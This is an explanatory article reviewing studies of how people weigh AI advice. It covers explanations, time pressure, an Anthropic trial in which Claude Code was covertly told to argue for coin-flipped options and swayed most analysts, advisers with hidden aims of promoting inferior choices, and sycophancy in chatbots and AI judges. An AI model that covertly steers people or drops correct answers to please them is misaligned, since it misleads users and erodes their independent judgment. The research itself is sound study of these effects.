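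One reason may be that wrong answers also come with explanations. An AI that wrongly predicts a student will drop out may cite missed credits and debt, and both may be real. Participants can confirm these facts without learning whether the prediction is right. To judge the prediction, they would have to decide whether the AI weighted the facts correctly, which is about as hard as making the prediction themselves.

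Many people don't read the explanations closely. In the later round of the study, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one explanation, and 87% of participants failed to follow it. The AI had agreed with everyone's initial answer in that case, so they had little reason to read on. People generally spent about twice as long on their final answer when the AI disagreed with them. But across all cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation 44.8% of the time. People who skim may assume the AI has good reasons because its explanation looks detailed.

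Cohen and colleagues showed students the AI's answer first and then its explanation, to separate the effects of the two. Going by the percentages, in disagreements where the AI was right, students had the right answer in 70 of 108 cases after seeing the AI's answer and in 67 after seeing the explanation. In disagreements where the AI was wrong, they were right in 33 of 98 cases both times. Their average confidence still rose from 3.61 to 3.81 across the experiment, so the explanations made them more confident but not more accurate.

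For the people judging praise, adding written reasons lowered the error rate from about 16% to 13% when the AI was right but raised it from about 72% to 78% when the AI was wrong, based on Chen and colleagues' figures averaged over both groups. Highlighting the relevant words had no significant effect in either case. Highlighted passages also made no difference in *Knowing About Knowing*.

Rainey and colleagues' heatmaps did worse. Even before participants saw the AI's diagnosis, the heatmaps lowered their accuracy by 3.5 points in cases the AI got wrong and made no difference in cases it got right.

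### When explanations help people check

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which explanations seem to have helped with both right and wrong advice. They gave 80 students ten questions from the law school admission test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, and chose the questions so that six of those answers were right and four were wrong. Different students saw different kinds of support, and none recorded an initial answer.

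| Support | Chose AI's answer when it was right | Found right answer when AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw the AI's explanations were more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. Greater willingness to agree with the AI couldn't alone explain this, because it would have made students less accurate when the AI was wrong. The researchers had asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on each of the four options, including those it rejected. Students could therefore compare its comments and perhaps notice that another option fitted the argument better.

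The explanations may also have taught students how to approach the question, which would improve their answers even if the students were no better at judging the AI. Without initial answers, it is hard to separate the two effects. Each group had only 20 students, and the results for wrong advice depend on just four questions.

The same kind of support did much less for abstract puzzles. In another experiment with 100 students, those who saw a language model's explanation chose its answer 84.2% of the time when the model was right, but found the right answer only 16.2% of the time when the model was wrong. When students saw probabilities for each option, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. These differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest a trade-off rather than a general improvement. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit arguments better than pictures,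 because readers have to translate a description of a picture back into shapes and positions.

An AI's probabilities help only if they differ between right and wrong answers. On the law school questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. On the puzzles, a different AI spread its probabilities more widely, and they contained information that people didn't fully use. The researchers calculated that a simple rule would have achieved 69.5% accuracy, compared with the students' 60.5%. The rule accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise kept the student's answer.

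### Explanations under pressure

Haduong and Smith tested explanations on 302 people judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive, who all recorded initial answers. Some saw highlighted words, and others saw explanations from ChatGPT, which the researchers had asked to justify whichever label the AI had given. ChatGPT could justify either label, for example by saying that a review is deceptive because it "overly praises the hotel without mentioning any potential downsides". A reader can easily check that the review mentions no downsides, but this doesn't show that it is deceptive, since a happy guest might not mention any either.

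Surprisingly, these generated explanations raised both the correction rate and the retention rate when participants were under no added pressure. Perhaps some of the justifications for wrong labels were weak enough to put people off. The benefit disappeared under pressure, and a statistical analysis of all the conditions linked explanations to lower retention. Highlighted words lowered the correction rate, although Schemmer and colleagues found that the same technique raised it on a very similar task. These results are too inconsistent to support recommending either kind of explanation.

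Time pressure did more consistent harm to people who saw explanations. When they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn a bonus, both rates fell, significantly for those who saw generated explanations. This suggests that people became worse at choosing when to switch. Haduong and Smith think that rushed participants relied more on the AI, as one participant described doing, but that should have raised the correction rate. Participants used only about 20 of their 30 seconds, so some of the rushing was unnecessary.

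A financial penalty for wrong answers made people spend 40% longer on their initial answers and 10% longer considering the advice, but it didn't reliably improve their choices. Among people who saw generated explanations, the correction rate fell by 5% and the retention rate by 8%. Among people who saw highlighted words, the correction rate rose, but not above that of people who saw no explanation, and the retention rate stayed the same.

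### AI errors that follow a pattern

People might find it easier to judge an AI whose errors follow an obvious pattern. In an experiment on colds, flu and dengue fever, von Felten and colleagues compared an AI model they had trained mostly on dengue cases with one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. Participants recorded initial answers and saw 30 right and 30 wrong answers from each model, so both models appeared equally accurate.

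With the balanced model, people corrected 55% of their errors and kept 58% of their right answers. With the dengue-heavy model, they corrected 12% of their errors and kept 75% of their right answers. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the AI's bias and stopped trusting it even when it was right.

Their suspicion was reasonable given what they knew. The instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe, but the researchers drew the cases from a dataset that had as many dengue patients as cold patients. Someone who relied on the instructions would have rejected many correct dengue diagnoses. The low correction rate may therefore partly reflect misleading background information, and people who knew how common each disease was among the cases might have used the AI's advice better.

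Their suspicion didn't fully protect them either. Over the trials, participants who saw the dengue-heavy model's advice began to choose dengue more often in their *initial* answers, much as Glickman and Sharot's participants had picked up the AI's bias toward classifying faces as sad.

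## AI that argues its case on questions without an agreed answer

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI's answer was a label on a screen that people could accept or reject. Chat assistants also give reasons and reply to objections. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, also do part of the work, such as writing the code for a data analysis. Someone who disagrees with an agent about a result may be disagreeing with the system that produced it.

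Many questions in such work have no agreed answer. Two competent analysts can measure a farm's productivity in different ways, and no later test will prove either of them wrong. Researchers then can't classify revisions as beneficial or harmful, so they can't calculate a correction rate or a retention rate. They can still measure how much an AI influences people's choices by randomly assigning the side the AI takes.

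### A coin flip for the agent's opinion

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a trial of this kind on October 27, 2026. Its *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the assumption being tested, that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. For *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of working out what causes what) to analyze data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

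The data came from a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service for its members. The board wanted to know whether to roll the service out to all farms or discontinue it, and would keep it if it raised productivity by about 3–4%. The board hadn't defined productivity. Before making a recommendation, the analysts had to decide how to define it and settle three other questions. Each of the four questions had two defensible options.

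For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial, hidden instructions told the agent to promote that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts guessed that someone had set the agent's opinions in advance. Across the four analytical decisions, they ended up with the option it favored 86% of the time.

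### Measuring influence without right answers

Randomly assigning which answer an agent argues for separates its influence from agreement that would have happened anyway. Suppose that, on their own, 70 of 100 analysts would measure crop yield per hectare and 30 would measure yield per dollar of operating costs. If a coin flip decides which measure the agent favors for each analyst, and the agent has no influence, about 35 of the 70 and 15 of the 30 will agree with it by chance. The total will be about 50 however popular either measure is. If the agent always favored yield per hectare, 70 analysts would agree with it even if it had no influence.

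The measure compares the two groups that the coin flip creates:

Influence = share choosing option A when the agent favors A − share choosing option A when the agent favors B

When the groups are the same size, the influence equals twice the agreement rate minus 100%, so agreement of 50% means no influence. Agreement of 86% means an influence of 72 percentage points, the trial's main result (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If no analyst picked an option to oppose the agent, then in 72% of the decisions the analyst would have chosen the agent's option whichever one the coin flip assigned to it. The other 28% would have been the same either way, and half of those matched the agent's option by chance.

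Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options for each decision. The agreement rates come from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). The last column applies the formula to these rates.

| Decision | Options | Agreement with the agent | Influence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 |
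| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% | 80 |
| Comparison method | Changes over time between groups, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% | 64 |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% | 62 |

A coin flip also decided whether the agent favored or opposed a rollout in the final recommendation, where its lean had less effect. 新智元 reports that 54% of analysts recommended a rollout when the agent favored one and 36% when it opposed one. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p=0.069). They also looked at whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate didn't support, and found an effect of 23 points that was not significant either.

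By then, however, the earlier choices had already done much to shape the recommendation. Each could change the estimated benefit by several percentage points, enough to move it across the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's randomly assigned leans correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

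### Analysts who had already taken a side

Most of these decisions involved no change of mind. KIberblick reports that in 77% of them, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. Many of those analysts probably had no view yet. The analysts who had already taken a side are more like the people in the earlier experiments, who had an answer and then were shown a different one.

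According to 新智元, analysts expressed a preference before the agent gave its own in 38 of roughly 200 decisions (four for each of 50 analysts). They switched 60% of the time when the agent then argued for the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. The 6% is a rough indication of how often analysts would have switched anyway. The two rates differ by about 54 points, and Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect of the agent's preference on switching at 53 points (p<0.001).

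The sample is small. The rounded percentages fit 12 switches in 20 disagreements and one switch in 18 agreements. The true switch rate when the AI disagreed could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, and the range would be wider if a few analysts supplied many of the cases. Still, chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap this large.

The effect on switching was one of four quantities in a public analysis plan. Such plans stop researchers from choosing the best-looking result after they have seen the data. But KIberblick notes that the researchers registered this plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so early observations could have influenced it. This matters little for the 72-point effect, which is too large and too consistent across the four decisions to depend on small choices in the analysis. It matters more for the 38 cases, because a slightly different rule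 for what counts as taking a side could add or remove several of them.

A side taken in conversation is also less definite than a recorded initial answer. Analysts with a firm but unspoken preference weren't counted as taking a side, but those who mentioned a mild preference early might have been, so some of the people who switched may have had only a weak preference.

Tamkin described an analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before turning to the agent, Claude. Claude wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two of the decisions. The analyst accepted its recommendation in one short line.

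Taking a side first may still have offered some protection. If the lean's effect was 72 points across all of the roughly 200 decisions and 54 points in the 38 where analysts took a side first, it must have been about 76 points in the rest. But nobody assigned analysts to take a side first, and those who did may have held stronger views.

The 60% switch rate is close to the 69% among Reverberi and colleagues' endoscopists, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a doctor who gives up a right diagnosis has made a mistake, while an analyst can switch between defensible options without making one. An analyst may also reasonably decide that a slight preference isn't worth an argument.

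The agent also made it easy to agree. The researchers attributed its influence to "making the case for only one option", and it rarely explained why a competent specialist might choose the other. In 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when they explained their choices, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. These figures don't necessarily show that the agent influenced analysts without their noticing, because the analysts were asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and people naturally answer that with a reason, whoever first suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along with the agent.

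Analysts' experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably change how much the agent influenced them, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). But the trial had only 50 analysts, so it could have missed any differences that weren't large. The participants knew their statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. Specialists working on a subject they know well might be influenced less.

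### Why influence doesn't show harm or benefit

An agent could reach an influence of 72 points by talking people out of poor choices or out of good ones, so the score doesn't show whether this agent made the analyses better or worse. The coin flips also made its opinions useless as a guide to which option was better, although its arguments might still have been informative. An ordinary agent's opinions might be worth following, so the trial can't show that people should defer less.

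The measure also doesn't show what people would have chosen without an agent, because both groups it compares had one. In the invented example, 70% of analysts would choose yield per hectare without an agent. If 95% chose it when the agent favored it and 23% when the agent opposed it, the influence would be 72 points. The influence would also be 72 points if those shares were 86% and 14%. But the agent's opposition would have lowered the share from 70% by 47 points in the first case and by 56 points in the second.

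新智元 reports that 11 further analysts chose to work without AI, and that six of them (55%) made serious methodological or coding errors that invalidated their results, compared with three of the 50 (6%) who used the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. Because these 11 people chose their own group, they may have differed from the rest in skill or motivation. Still, the figures make it plausible that an agent can prevent plain errors while also settling matters of judgment.

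*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) found that, among 20 professionals who all used the same agent for a data-science hiring test, those who delegated more got through more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, but finished less of it. People who use an agent may therefore do better than people who don't, while the heaviest users do worse than those who keep checking.

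In the trial, coin flips decided which way the agent leaned, so it pushed different analysts in different directions. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. An ordinary agent outside the laboratory would push most analysts the same way, and several teams could then reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as independent confirmation.

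### People with personal dilemmas

In a September 2026 University of Michigan study of 482 adults with personal dilemmas, participants' confidence in their choice did not fall significantly when a chatbot disagreed with them. This seems to conflict with the finding for the analysts, who usually gave up their first choice when the agent opposed it.

The two studies measured different things, which might alone account for the contrast. People can switch and be just as confident in their new choice as they were in the old one, or become much less sure of a decision and still stick to it. Confidence would have been a poor measure of influence in the Anthropic trial, where the effect on choices was 72 points. On a scale from 0 to 100, analysts who had followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71 for confidence in their recommendation, and those who had resisted at least once averaged 73.

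The chatbot may have had an effect even if the result isn't statistically significant. Some people may have become less confident while others, annoyed or prompted to think of better reasons, became more confident. The average would then barely change.

Personal stakes may make people harder to persuade. An analyst has little reason to care whether a fictional cooperative weights its farms by size, but people with a dilemma of their own must live with the outcome. They also know things about their lives that a chatbot can learn only from them. An experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* offers some support for this explanation. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that 233 people rated four options before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting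 an inferior option. These advisers shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial scenarios, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and by up to 20 points in emotional ones, such as a fight with a close friend.

A shift of 20 points is still considerable, so an AI can influence people even on personal subjects. But the researchers wrote these scenarios, and people may be less willing to change a decision about their own friend. The researchers also designed one of the four options to be the best, which isn't the case in real dilemmas.

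Who does the work may matter as much as the stakes. In the Anthropic trial, the agent wrote the code and had detailed information about the data. An analyst who rejected its proposal had to defend the rejection against a program that had done much of the work, and perhaps ask it to redo some of it. When someone brings a chatbot a personal dilemma, the chatbot usually only discusses it. No experiment has separated the two explanations by having an agent do the work for one group and only comment on it for another.

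People who have worried about a dilemma for weeks probably also hold a stronger first view than analysts who have just seen a dataset. Egocentric discounting should be stronger when people can recall many reasons of their own. The analyst who planned for 40 minutes still gave way, so preparation isn't always enough, but we can't tell from one case how much it usually helps.

A chatbot can weaken people's commitment to a decision even when it rarely disagrees with them. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examines a randomized trial in which some people planned their careers with a chatbot and others answered the same questions in a written survey. Those who used the chatbot ended up less committed to their plans and more doubtful, although it almost never challenged them. The survey asked for each decision once, while the chatbot asked again when people hesitated. The people it pressed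 most ended up with the most doubts, though they may have been the least sure to begin with. A study that measures only what happens after a chatbot disagrees would miss this effect.

### When the AI gives way first

In the three-step procedure, the AI's answer is fixed before the person says anything. In a chat, people often include their own answer in the question, and the AI may then adopt it, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. If the person is wrong and the AI would otherwise have been right, an agreeable reply removes the disagreement that could have led to a correction, and it looks like a second opinion in the person's favor.

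The career chatbot had instructions to challenge people gently and not to flatter them, but it almost never challenged anyone, and it praised people in half of its replies.

Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, measured how a suggestion changes a chatbot's diagnosis. In March 2026 they gave five chatbots 200 dental radiology cases, each in three versions. One version was neutral, one added that the finding was thought to be associated with a particular wrong diagnosis, and one credited the same wrong diagnosis to a specialist. The chatbots' accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 65.0% on the neutral version and from 28.5% to 44.0% on the specialist version. On the specialist version, their stated confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers, so it did not help identify errors.

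Giving weight to a specialist's opinion is reasonable, and the chatbots might give less weight to a user's own guess. The researchers also left the chatbots' extra reasoning features off. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) used remarks closer to those of an ordinary user. It tested AI judges, which are models that check whether another AI agent has completed a task. Its researchers contradicted the verdicts the judges had reached unaided. A hedged comment from someone who admitted to only skimming the work made the judges abandon 4–15% of their correct verdicts, depending on the dataset.

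A confident remark credited to a senior expert had a much larger effect. One judge was right on 395 of 500 software tasks before seeing the remark. Afterward, it abandoned 146 of those right verdicts (37%) and corrected 67 of its 105 wrong ones (64%), so its accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. It changed its verdict more often when it had been wrong, so it wasn't simply copying the expert. Its d′, calculated with the signal detection formula, was about 0.69, higher than the 0.43 for people in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets.

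At these rates, sycophancy could reduce how much the AI helps in the thousand-question example. The AI there disagrees with the person 380 times and is right in 240 of those cases. If the person types in each answer first, and the AI drops 37% of its right objections and 64% of its wrong ones, about 151 right objections and 51 wrong ones remain. If the careful person still accepts half of the right ones and a fifth of the wrong ones, they correct 76 errors instead of 120 and make 10 new errors instead of 28. Their accuracy rises to 76.6% instead of 79.2%. The remaining objections are more trustworthy (right 75% of the time, up from 63%), but the AI has also falsely confirmed 89 wrong answers. Most users sound less authoritative than a senior expert, so the usual loss of accuracy is probably smaller.

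AI agents that analyze data can also change their conclusions even when nobody proposes an answer to the specific question. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) gave three commercial agents identical samples of financial data and asked whether the data contained a real signal for timing investments. It varied only one sentence about earlier research, which was skeptical, optimistic or absent. One agent, Opus, reported a signal in 32% of cases when the sentence was skeptical, 46% when it was absent and 61% when it was optimistic. For the other two agents, the gap between the skeptical and optimistic versions was 40 and 53 percentage points.

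This is the same method as the coin flip, but here the instructions influence the AI. It has the same limit, because earlier research is legitimate evidence and an agent that considers it isn't necessarily being sycophantic. But the optimistic sentence also led the agents to report more signals in samples that contained none.

Typing an answer into the chat may change an AI's reply, because it gives the AI something to agree with. Writing the answer on paper before consulting the AI keeps a record of it without that risk. In the Anthropic trial, the agent had hidden instructions to keep arguing for its side, so the 60% switch rate applies to an agent that argued back. Without those instructions, it might have accepted some of the analysts' first choices without raising the objection.
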